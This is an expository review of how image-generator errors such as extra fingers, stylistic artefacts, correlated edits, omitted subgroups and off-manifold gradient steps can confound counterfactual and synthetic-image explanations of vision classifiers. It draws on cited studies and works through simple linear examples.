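# Generator errors and off-manifold images as confounds in generative explanations of vision models

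## How generated images are used to explain a classifier, and what can confound the result

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", or the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its developers can count how often the highest score goes to the right class, but they can't tell from that count which features of an image produced the score. The classifier may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanied the class during training but does not define it. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) describes one case in which graffiti often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet's training photographs, and classifiers can confidently label graffiti "freight car" when the picture contains no freight car.

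To find out which features affect a classifier's scores, researchers alter an image and measure how the scores change. They need pairs of images that differ only in one feature, such as the same face with and without a beard, but real photographs rarely provide them. Many researchers therefore use a generator, a second model that makes or edits images. A generative explanation is an account of a classifier's behaviour based on its response to such images, and the target classifier is the classifier under study. Generators have faults of their own, such as drawing hands badly, changing the hair when asked for make-up, or leaving textures that no camera would record. The target classifier responds to the whole image, so a researcher can draw a false conclusion about it from a score change that a generator fault caused.

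### How a generator makes an image

One of the two common designs in this work is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a network G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image G(z). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones, and the two train against each other. The list z is called a latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Neighbouring codes usually give similar images, so moving a code in a well-chosen direction can gradually age a face or add a beard.

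A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. During training, developers mix a real image x with random noise ε and train a network to recover the image, the noise, or some combination of the two. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) uses the mixture t·x + (1 − t)·ε, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all image). To generate an image, the program draws fresh noise at t = 0. At each step, it moves the mixture a short way along the network's estimate of x − ε, the direction from noise to image. Li and He use 50 steps by default.

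Running the diffusion steps on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) instead used an encoder to reduce an image to a smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion steps run on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The latent space of this kind of model is the space of such grids. Extra layers make each denoising step depend on the text prompt. Li and He call latent diffusion the default choice in the field.

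When someone edits a photograph this way, the decoder redraws the whole picture from its compressed form, including the parts that nobody wanted to change, and the copy is never exact. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) notes that reconstruction quality sets an upper limit on the quality of any image the model can produce.

Some samplers add no randomness after the initial noise, so the finished image is a fixed function of that noise and the prompt. Augustin and his co-authors use this property to compute how a small change in either would alter the target classifier's output, and then adjust both to move the output in the direction they want. Editing a real photograph starts from the internal code that reproduces it, and finding that code is called inversion.

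### The data manifold

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers produces meaningless static. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. An image in this region can change in only a few independent ways, such as becoming slightly brighter or shifting slightly to the left, and still be a natural image. An off-manifold image lies outside the region, even if it looks normal to a person.

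Researchers have not settled how thin the region is. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the number of independent directions from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, and found 26 to 43 for ImageNet and 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later work found such figures to be severe underestimates; a method based on diffusion models gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Even 152 is well below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Treating the region as a single surface is also a simplification. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) measured each class separately, found different dimensions, and concluded that a collection of separate surfaces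 describes images better. The main difficulty for explanations is that nobody has a formula for the region, so nobody can check directly whether a given image lies in it.

### What researchers do with generated images

The most common product is the counterfactual image, a version of an image edited as little as possible so that the target classifier assigns it to another class. The idea comes from decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. The equivalent in medical imaging is a brain scan that the classifier labels "no tumour", edited until the label becomes "tumour". The reader compares the two scans and takes the difference to be what the classifier relies on. If the difference has no causal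 connection with the class, the usual reading is that the classifier may have learned a shortcut (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

Researchers also synthesise images from scratch to excite one neuron inside the classifier, or the output for one class. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for the generator code y that maximises

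Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where Φ is the activation of the chosen neuron and the second term, with a small weight λ, keeps the code from growing too large. They argued that such images settle a question which real photographs leave open. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass may excite the "lawn mower" neuron because of the mower or because of the grass. If an image made purely to excite the neuron also contains grass, the neuron probably responds to grass.

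That inference holds only if the generator has no bias towards grass, and a generator trained on ImageNet has learned from many photographs of mowers on lawns. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their images reflect what activates the neuron or what the generator tends to produce. They trained three new classifiers, each on a thousand ordinary classes plus a thousand classes of altered photographs. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one classifier, recoloured them for another and blurred them for the third. When the same generator made images for the altered classes, they came out shuffled, recoloured or blurred to match. So the generator does not force every picture into a normal layout with normal colours, but the experiment did not test whether it adds grass to pictures of mowers.

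Synthetic test sets, by contrast, are used to find whole groups of images that the classifier gets wrong. The simplest method fills in a prompt template with objects and properties, generates images for each combination, and counts the errors. Augustin and his co-authors instead searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, by maximising the difference between the probabilities that the two assign to a class. One classifier was built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. They found images of spoons on wooden tables that the CLIP classifier labelled "wooden spoon", and images of waffles that it labelled "waffle iron". They then retrieved real photographs of the same kind from a large web collection and saw the same mistakes.

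### The counterfactual problem

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. For an input x, a classifier f and a wanted output y′, they look for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance between the original and the altered input. They raise λ until the classifier's output is close enough to y′.

This method works fairly well for a loan application with a handful of entries. For images, it tends to find an adversarial perturbation, a barely visible pattern spread over the whole image that flips the classifier's decision but is no use to a person as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues suspected that the perturbed images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and they insisted that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as being close to the original input. They also warned that counterfactuals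 for natural images would be unreliable until someone could characterise the space of real images.

The standard formulation adds the missing condition. In the version of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

where f is positive for the original class, so that a negative value means a changed answer, and M is the data manifold. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, express the last condition as a probability: the density of real data at x′ must be at least some threshold ε. In their definitions, a counterfactual and an adversarial example are both close to the original and both receive the new label. They differ only in whether the density is above or below the threshold.

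Since the true density is unknown, Vaeth and colleagues use the one their generator has learned and search only among images that the generator would produce. Most other methods make the same substitution in some form. The requirement that x′ be a possible real image then becomes a requirement that the generator can produce it, so the explanation is only as good as the match between the learned density and the true one.

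Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that an audit of a medical classifier does not require clinically plausible images. If a small change that looks nothing like disease flips the answer to "disease", the auditor wants to know. Bender and colleagues likewise prefer a crude image that correctly exposes the feature the classifier uses to a beautiful one that does not. Both arguments are sound when the goal is to find any weakness. A claim that the classifier relies on a particular feature in ordinary scans needs more support, because the response to an impossible image is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

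### Real, generable and familiar images

The words "realistic", "on-manifold" and "in-distribution" often stand in for one another in this literature. They cover three sets of images that overlap without coinciding:

- Real images: anything a camera or scanner could record. This is the data manifold proper.
- Generable images: those the generator produces with appreciable probability.
- Familiar images: those similar to the target classifier's training data.

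Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, call the set of all outputs of a diffusion model the model-induced manifold, and treat it as an approximation of the data manifold. The approximation includes images that are not on the data manifold, such as malformed hands with six fingers. They attribute this to the model having learned directions of variation that don't exist in reality, such as a freely varying number of fingers. A search limited to images the model can generate can therefore meet every condition the researcher set and still return an impossible image.

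Real images can also be unfamiliar. A classifier may have seen nothing in training like a photograph of a fire engine half under flood water. An odd response to that photograph would show how the classifier really behaves, but only on rare inputs. Augustin and his co-authors found a milder case when they compared two ImageNet classifiers of different design. Their search produced empty wine glasses, which one classifier labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine". Wine glasses are real objects, but the researchers judged both labels wrong because the image contained no object from ImageNet's list.

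The generator's training data also limit which classifier failures a search can find. If the generator cannot produce the flooded fire engine, searching its images will not show the researcher how the classifier treats one. Augustin and his co-authors acknowledge this limit, stating that their method can find any failure provided the diffusion model can generate an image that causes it.

### What can cause a response

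Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, examined a classifier that scores faces from 0 to 1 for smiling. Both the classifier and their GAN learned from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "heavy make-up" and "no beard". For each label, the researchers inferred latent codes for 800 faces with the attribute and 800 without. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups of codes and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary, d. Adding d to a face's code should then add the attribute to the face. Their measure of the classifier's sensitivity is the average, over many codes z, of

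f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

A value far from zero means that the edit consistently raises or lowers the smile score. The score changed with the make-up edit and several others, even though make-up should be irrelevant to smiling and the mouths looked nearly identical to the researchers.

This classifier may treat make-up as evidence about smiling. Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so the classifier could have learned to use make-up as a shortcut. This explanation is correct if the make-up itself changed the score.

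Denton and colleagues noticed that editing make-up often changed hair style and colour too, and sometimes added or removed a beard. These unrequested changes are called correlated changes, and they occur because the features appeared together in the training data. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) explains that a linear boundary fitted to biased data is itself biased, so a step across it also changes the correlated attributes. Denton and colleagues had balanced their groups for smiling and gender to reduce the effect, but the hair still changed, so the classifier may be responding to hair and ignoring make-up.

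The score may also have shifted only because the edited image contains a texture or faint pixel pattern unlike anything in the classifier's training photographs, and not because of any feature a person could name. Denton and colleagues compare one generated image with another, which largely cancels artefacts common to both but not those that grow with the size of the edit.

On CelebA photographs, the researchers found that the classifier wrongly reported a smile for 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without. Generator artefacts cannot explain a gap in real photographs, so the classifier must respond to make-up or something that accompanies it. But celebrities who wear heavy make-up also differ from the others in their hair, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of make-up and hair. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people which differences they perceive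 between the original and the edited face, which would reveal a change in hair but not a pattern too faint to see.

Several causes can also act at once. A neural network's response to make-up and hair together may not equal the sum of its responses to each, so even a correct list of the changes does not show how much each contributed. Kelly and colleagues describe the same difficulty for medical counterfactuals, where a changed scan may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's representation of a normal image, or artefacts of the search procedure.

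The generator can also confound the other uses of generated images. When an image is synthesised to activate a lawn-mower neuron, grass may appear because the neuron responds to it or because the generator's training images showed mowers on lawns. In a synthetic test set, a prompt for a wooden spoon may produce a picture of a metal one, and a classifier that correctly doesn't label it wooden is then marked wrong.

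## Errors that image generators make and how they are mistaken for classifier behaviour

A metal spoon drawn for the prompt "wooden spoon" is one example of a wider problem that *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) divides into three kinds. The paper's method, PromptAttack, searches for subgroups of a class that a classifier often gets wrong, such as small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. It fills a prompt template with the class name and a choice of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image latent diffusion model, then draws 16 images per prompt, and PromptAttack ranks the prompts by how low the classifier scores the correct class.

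The quantity they want is the classifier's excess risk on a subgroup z:

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

Here R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss on real images from the subgroup, and R_B(z) is the loss that even a perfect classifier would incur because some images are ambiguous. Real images of rare subgroups are hard to come by, so Metzen and colleagues use generated ones. They also set R_B(z) to zero, because they choose subgroups in which every image should clearly belong to one class. Both steps assume that the generator draws what the prompt describes. It can fail to do so in three ways:

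- Out of subgroup: the image shows the class but not the requested details, such as a white minivan where the prompt said orange.
- Out of class: the image does not show the class.
- Out of distribution: the image is unlike any real one.

### The wrong conclusion that each error produces

Suppose most of the images generated for "orange minivan in snow" show white minivans on dry roads. The classifier labels them correctly, and the researcher reports that it classifies orange minivans in snow accurately. Metzen and colleagues estimated how often the generator makes this kind of error by generating 40,000 images of cars in 100 combinations of colour, background and body type. A classifier built on CLIP recovered the requested combination for about 89% of the images, and for at least 85% in every combination. CLIP also makes mistakes, so some of the remaining 11% did match the requested combination.

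Out-of-class images, by contrast, make a good classifier look bad. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of every ImageNet class. For "nail" it produced screws, nuts and bolts, and for "drake", which in ImageNet is a duck, it produced the performer. As with the metal spoon, if the classifier correctly answers "screw", an automatic test marks this as an error. Even a perfect classifier has a high loss on these images, so R_B(z) is large and subtracting it would cancel the apparent failure. PromptAttack sets R_B(z) to zero, so the failure stays in the results. Metzen and colleagues call this a false positive systematic error. They score each subgroup by its median image, which limits the effect of a few wrong images but not of a majority. They concede that these cases can't be reliably identified without something like a person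 checking the images.

Checking with CLIP would not have caught the errors in the generated nail images. Marwood and colleagues matched images to the nearest class name in CLIP's representation, and 84% of the generated "nail" images matched "nail", compared with only 58% of real photographs of nails. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode its prompts, so both models misrepresent nails in the same way.

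Stable Diffusion's images for "hammer" mostly showed shapes that resembled no coherent object. A low "hammer" score on such an image is not evidence that the classifier has trouble recognising hammers. The label it gives instead is also poor evidence of how it labels photographs, since no photograph contains that shape.

A loss of image quality does not always matter, however. Metzen and colleagues rigged a CLIP-based classifier to fail on one kind of car and checked whether PromptAttack would find the fault. PromptAttack still worked well when Stable Diffusion ran for only five denoising steps, which visibly damaged the images. It did much worse when they replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a later version, whose images they found less faithful to the prompt. In that test, faithfulness to the prompt mattered more than image quality.

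Marwood and colleagues also measured how much these errors can distort an overall result. An ImageNet classifier scored 80.8% on real photographs and 68.5% on generated images of the same classes. They then checked the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and reworded 105 prompts whose only fault was ambiguity. This raised the score to 72.2%, so ambiguous prompts for about a tenth of the classes caused about 30% of the apparent drop in accuracy. The rest came from a mixture of the classifier's own weaknesses, other generator errors and differences between ImageNet and the generator in what a class name covers. For example, ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show clay jars with distinctive labels, while Stable Diffusion generates whiskey jugs of any kind.

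### Malformed hands and neuron 73

Augustin and colleagues got malformed hands in some of the images they generated to show what single neurons respond to. For each neuron in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, they took the five training photographs that activated it most and had a vision-language model list the objects in them. They then generated eight images of each object with Stable Diffusion. Starting from the object whose images gave the highest average activation, they adjusted the noise and the encoded prompt to raise the activation further. The images for neuron 73 show Stable Diffusion's typical trouble with hands and feet.

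Several explanations predict these same pictures. The neuron may respond to hands and feet of any shape, in which case the distortion comes from the generator alone. It may respond more strongly to distorted shapes, such as a long row of parallel fingers, and the search may have moved towards them because they raised the activation. Or it may respond to something that accompanies hands and feet, such as bare skin.

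Augustin and colleagues report that their generated images can activate a neuron more strongly than any training photograph. Either a very clear example of an ordinary feature or an exaggerated shape that no photograph contains could have this effect, so the activation value alone is not enough to tell which one the image shows.

To separate the explanations, a researcher needs two images that differ only in the shape of the hand. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, built more than 10,000 pairs of this kind to train generators to draw bodies correctly. They started with generated people whose anatomy looked right. For some, they regenerated one region with an instruction to introduce an anatomical error, and for others they distorted the pose skeleton that guides the drawing. On a similarity scale where 1 means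 identical, the two images in a pair score 0.98 outside the altered region and 0.53 inside it. If neuron 73 responded equally to both images across many pairs, the distortion would come from the generator, whereas a stronger response to the malformed versions would mean that the distortion reflects what the neuron responds to.

### Why diffusion models draw extra fingers

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, offer an explanation. A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the training data. They define a hallucination as an output x for which the density of real data q(x) is practically zero. Mode interpolation occurs when the model produces a point between two possible examples x and y,

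θx + (1 − θ)y, with θ between 0 and 1

and no real example lies there.

The researchers first showed the effect with single numbers instead of images. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it practically never occurs in such data. Yet when they drew 100 million samples from the model, some fell in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. Fewer did so with more training data, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made samples in the wider gap much rarer.

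The cause lies in the score function, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

The score gives the direction in which the data become more probable, and each denoising step uses it to move the sample that way. The correct score points down towards 1 just below 1.5 and up towards 2 just above it. In the last denoising steps, when little noise remains, this change is a jump. A neural network learns a smooth approximation, which replaces the jump with a slope. Near the middle of the slope the learned score is small, so a sample can finish there. Aithal and colleagues tested this account by running the same sampling procedure with the exact score in place of the learned one, and the intermediate values disappeared.

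They then trained a model on 64 × 64 pixel images divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. Averaging the pixels of an image with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two faint squares, but the model generated two solid ones, so the error cannot be a simple blend of pixels. Aithal and colleagues argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation. When they plotted that representation in two dimensions, the images with two squares lay between those with one at the top and those with one at the bottom. Such plots can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the test with the exact score.

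Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, from a collection in which 190 people opened and closed their fingers against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. These errors appeared even though the hands in the training photographs were neither small nor partly hidden. The small and often partly hidden hands in ordinary photographs, a common explanation for such errors, therefore cannot be the whole cause. The experiment does not rule out another common explanation, that hands are hard to draw because they have so many joints and poses. Nobody knows the exact score function for photographs of hands, so the decisive test from the one-dimensional case cannot be run here. Aithal and colleagues present mode interpolation as a hypothesis about large generators.

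### How often hands go wrong

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured the error rate under controlled conditions. They collected 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers, and used them to fine-tune a latent diffusion model that had been trained to generate celebrity faces. For each sampling method, they then generated 5,050 images with each of three random seeds. One network removed hands that were too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingertips on the rest. Three people checked 500 images and found that the first network was right for more than 96% and the second for more than 99%.

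| Sampling method | Steps | Wrong number of fingers | Blurred or deformed | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order solver | 25 | 12.95% | 18.06% | 31.01% |
| First-order solver | 100 | 14.55% | 10.63% | 25.19% |
| Second-order solver | 50 | 15.99% | 7.22% | 23.21% |
| Original random sampler | 1,000 | 10.75% | 2.39% | 13.14% |

Increasing the first-order solver's steps from 25 to 100 produced fewer blurred or deformed hands but slightly more hands with the wrong number of fingers. This makes the images worse for explaining a classifier, because a viewer will discard a blurred hand but may overlook a sharp one with six fingers.

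The usual measure of a generator's quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), does not reveal the problem either. It compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Fu and colleagues found that FID closely tracked the rate of blurred and deformed hands, but it correlated only weakly with wrong finger counts, and the direction of the correlation changed between datasets. When they trained a model to draw each hand together with its outline, wrong counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7% with the second-order solver at 50 steps, but the FID worsened from 23.4 to 32.1.

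These rates come from a small model trained for the experiment, and the newest commercial generators do better on easy cases. Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* compared Meta Muse, Gemini Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0, and the reviewer, who had expected mangled hands, found the results mostly competent. *Benchmark*, a series of test prompts from the software vendor IMG.LY, treats simple hands as solved for the leading models and tests hands that grip an object.

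Image generators still make errors on harder prompts. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), Hu, Zhao and colleagues wrote 651 deliberately complex prompts, about half for people or hands and half for objects or scenes. They gave each prompt to Midjourney, Imagen or FLUX and had people inspect 600 of the images. They excluded unreliable participants, which left 23, and counted an image as free of defects if most of these participants reported none. Only 18 images of people or hands were free of defects, compared with 136 of objects or scenes. If the 600 images were split in the same proportions as the prompts, those are about 6% and 45% of each group. The count covers defects of every kind, so the share of images with malformed hands could be lower than 94%.

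*ArtifactLens* (2026) compares the labels in five collections of flawed images, and a hand error is the most common label in each, with a share between 24% and 63%. These shares rank the faults but don't show how often generators make them. Li and colleagues propose a benchmark that would, using 500 prompts for human figures and scoring each generator by the share of its images that contain an anatomical error. Another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, judges the images. It agreed with people in 82% of cases, so small differences between generators would mean little.

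Progress in commercial generators is also of limited help. Methods like that of Augustin and colleagues compute gradients through the generator, so they need its weights and cannot use a model available only as an online service. Li and colleagues report that FLUX and SDXL, whose weights are public, still make errors with complex anatomy.

### Artefacts other than hands

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sorted the visible faults in pictures of people into five classes:

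- Anatomical implausibilities: extra fingers, an overlong neck, merged bodies.
- Stylistic artefacts: waxy or glossy skin, cinematic lighting, parts of the image that differ in sharpness.
- Functional implausibilities: slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, garbled text.
- Violations of physics: shadows that fall in different directions, a reflection that does not match the face.
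- Sociocultural implausibilities: swimwear at a funeral, a uniform with the wrong hat.

The researchers picked the 450 most realistic images from more than 3,000 made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and tested people on these mixed with 149 real photographs. Four of the researchers annotated the 218 generated images that had fooled people most often. Each of the first three classes appeared in nearly a third of these images, while violations of physics appeared in 20 and sociocultural implausibilities in 12. These figures cover only faults that survived the initial selection for realism. Unselected output would contain more faults, probably in different proportions.

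*SalArt-VQA* (2026) divides the errors of newer generators more finely, into a wrong number of small parts (such as fingers or wheels), parts joined in an impossible way, and misshapen parts. This division is useful for explanations because a classifier may respond differently to each type of error. For example, a car with five wheels still has normal wheels, so a classifier that relies on local detail may score it as an ordinary car.

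Stylistic artefacts are probably the easiest to mistake for classifier behaviour. A viewer can notice a sixth finger in one place and discount it, but waxy skin covers the whole face, and few people would list it as a difference between two pictures. Suppose an edit meant to make a face look younger also makes the skin glossy, and a smile classifier's score rises. The researcher will conclude that the classifier associates youth with smiling, though it may have responded to the gloss. Such artefacts remain common. Hu and colleagues found that Imagen produced the most defect-free images of the three generators they tested, but half of its images had defects that affected the whole picture, and participants often described an unrealistic, computer-graphics look.

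Human inspection is an imperfect way to detect generated images. In the study by Kamali and colleagues, participants recognised 76% of the generated images but mistook about a quarter of the real photographs for generated ones.

### Correlated changes

Correlated changes can occur even in a flawless picture. Make-up and hair changed together in the faces that Denton and colleagues generated, and clothing and gender are likely to do the same. For example, a researcher might test an occupation classifier by editing photographs of male doctors to show women. If the generator learned from pictures in which women seldom wear white coats, it may remove the coat along with the beard. The "doctor" score falls, and the researcher reports a gender bias. The classifier may have that bias, or it may have responded only to the missing coat.

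Editing models make many other unrequested changes. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that they may alter the canvas, misplace objects, neglect shadows and reflections, or draw a completely new image instead of applying the edit. Augustin and colleagues found that the first step of their counterfactual method, which swaps one class name for another in the prompt, sometimes rearranges the whole picture. They turned one photograph of a polar bear into images of a brown bear and an American black bear. The later optimisation recovered the original layout for the brown bear but not for the black bear.

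Random generator errors do less harm than errors correlated with the intended edit. If a generator shifts the background a different way in each image, the effects on the classifier's score tend to cancel, and the error in the average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images. But if it removes the white coat every time it changes the person's gender, the average measures the combined effect of gender and coat, however many images the researcher makes. When the edit concerns the face, a mask that confines it to one region can protect the coat, but not the hair around the face.

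A correlated change can even turn the picture into a different class. Metzen and colleagues found that VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, labelled 25% of their images of small orange minivans in snowy forests as snowplows. They explain that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snow, and that a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough. But Stable Diffusion also learned from photographs, so it may have picked up the same association and drawn some actual snowplows. The researchers answer that ConvNeXt-B, a newer classifier, gave that label to only 1% of the same images. ConvNeXt-B is unlikely to have missed so many real snowplows, so most of VGG16's snowplow labels are probably classifier errors.

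### Omission

A generator can also hide a classifier's failures by leaving things out. If it cannot draw the half-flooded fire engine, an audit using its images cannot show whether the classifier gets that case wrong. Metzen and colleagues warn that an audit can miss poor performance on a marginalised group of people in the same way.

Gaps in what a generator can draw are sometimes obvious. Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a photograph into a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, but Stable Diffusion does not associate the word with a dog and drew a human. The optimisation that followed restored the background but could not produce the dog. The researchers report that their evaluations did not run into the more serious case, in which a weakness of the classifier goes undetected because the generator lacks the relevant concept. This is only slightly reassuring, because when the generator cannot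 draw a subgroup, the search results do not show that it was missed.

Generators also omit things that they can draw well. When Metzen and colleagues used the plain prompt "An image of a car.", at least one of their 100 combinations of colour, background and body type turned up in fewer than one image in 10,000. When they named the combinations in the prompts, each made up at least one image in 200. Naming features only works for those that the researcher has thought of, and it fails for some classes. Marwood and colleagues requested quails of different sizes, ages and positions and got much the same bird each time.

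Marwood and colleagues' training experiments show how narrow a generator's range of images can be. A classifier trained only on Stable Diffusion's images scored 98.8% on new images from the same generator but 26.3% on ImageNet photographs. Part of the cause is the guidance setting, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At the default value of 7.5, the images are well lit, strongly coloured and alike. When the researchers lowered the setting to 2.5 and trained again, the score on photographs rose to 43.4%.

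The same change lowered the score of a classifier trained on real photographs from 72.2% to 59.2% on the generated images. Marwood and colleagues attribute the fall to the images' greater variety, which would mean that the default images had hidden some of the classifier's failures. But they also found that images become less coherent as guidance decreases, so some of the apparent failures may be pictures that no longer show the class. A researcher who lowers guidance to reduce omission therefore has more out-of-class images to remove.

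### Traces that people cannot see

An image can pass every visual check and still carry a statistical trace of its generator. Kamali and colleagues review studies of networks trained to detect generated images, and report that these detectors can learn regularities in the output of both GANs and diffusion models. For GANs, some of these regularities lie in the frequency spectrum, which describes how much of an image is coarse pattern and how much is fine. The traces differ between kinds of generator, so detectors trained on GAN images tend to miss images from diffusion models. The traces are also fragile. In one study cited in the review, cropping, resizing and compression reduced a detector's accuracy from 90% to 85%, and in another, cropping and compression left four detectors little better than guessing.

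This work shows that a vision network can respond to such traces when it is trained to do so. A target classifier usually isn't trained to detect them and may ignore them. Marwood and colleagues measured lower accuracy on generated images, but those images also differed from photographs in lighting, colour and content, so the traces may not be the cause. The risk is greatest when a researcher compares a real photograph with its edited copy, because only the copy carries the trace. Replacing the photograph with a null edit, which is the same photograph passed through the generator with no change requested, puts the trace in both images.

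## How an edit leaves the data manifold, and methods that keep it there

A null edit cancels the generator's trace, but it does not help when the search for a counterfactual image leaves the data manifold. Most searches follow the target classifier's gradient, which gives how much the score would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. Much of that gradient usually points away from real images, and following it produces the adversarial perturbations that Wachter and colleagues warned about.

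### Why the smallest change is usually adversarial

A photograph of a face can change along the manifold, for example by ageing or starting to smile. It can also change perpendicular to the manifold, for example by acquiring a faint fixed pattern of noise that no camera would record. The gradient at a real image x splits in the same way:

∇f(x) = g∥ + g⊥

where g∥ lies along the manifold and g⊥ is perpendicular to it. Even by the higher estimates of the manifold's dimension, the perpendicular directions far outnumber the others.

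Training does little to control g⊥. Real images hardly vary in the perpendicular directions, so a classifier can respond to changes in those directions in almost any way and still label every training photograph correctly. Its response to any one direction may be weak, but there are so many directions that the combined response can be large.

A linear classifier shows the effect exactly. Suppose the score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per direction. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), the smallest step that raises the score by m is

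δ = (m / ‖w‖²) w

Each direction's share of the rise is therefore proportional to the square of its weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score has weight 1 in one direction along the manifold and weight 0.1 in each of 10,000 perpendicular directions. Raising the score by 1 along the manifold takes a step of length 1. If the step can go in any direction, the shortest one has length 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖² = 1 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 101, so its length is 1/√101, or about 0.1. This step is about ten times shorter, so an unrestricted search for the smallest change will choose it.

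The perpendicular directions account for 100/101, or 99%, of the rise in the score. If the direction along the manifold is a smile, the mouth moves only 1/101 as far as it would in an edit confined to the manifold. The image moves about 0.001 along each perpendicular direction. A person sees the same face with the same expression, even though the score rises as much as it would in the confined edit.

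Even if each weight were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the 10,000 perpendicular directions would still supply half of the rise. Real classifiers are not linear, but a gradient step uses a linear approximation over a short distance, so the same arithmetic applies at every step of the search.

### Searching among a generator's codes

One remedy is to change the generator's code z instead of the pixels. To see what this does, let J be the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each pixel value for a small change in each number of the code. A gradient step in the code, and the resulting step in the image, are

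z′ = z + η Jᵀ∇f

x′ ≈ x + η J Jᵀ∇f

where η is the step size. The columns of J are the directions in which the generator can move the image. Multiplying by Jᵀ compares the gradient with each of them, and any part of the gradient perpendicular to all of them gives zero. In the linear example, a generator with a single code number that moves the image along the manifold would discard all 10,000 perpendicular weights.

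The matrix J Jᵀ also rescales the parts of the gradient it keeps. Suppose one code number controls the hair and another the mouth, and a unit change in the code alters the hair three times as much as the mouth. The step then multiplies the hair part of the gradient by nine relative to the mouth part. The search may therefore change the hair mainly because of how the generator arranges its codes, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the classifier is more sensitive to hair. The matrix J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ projects without rescaling but requires more computation.

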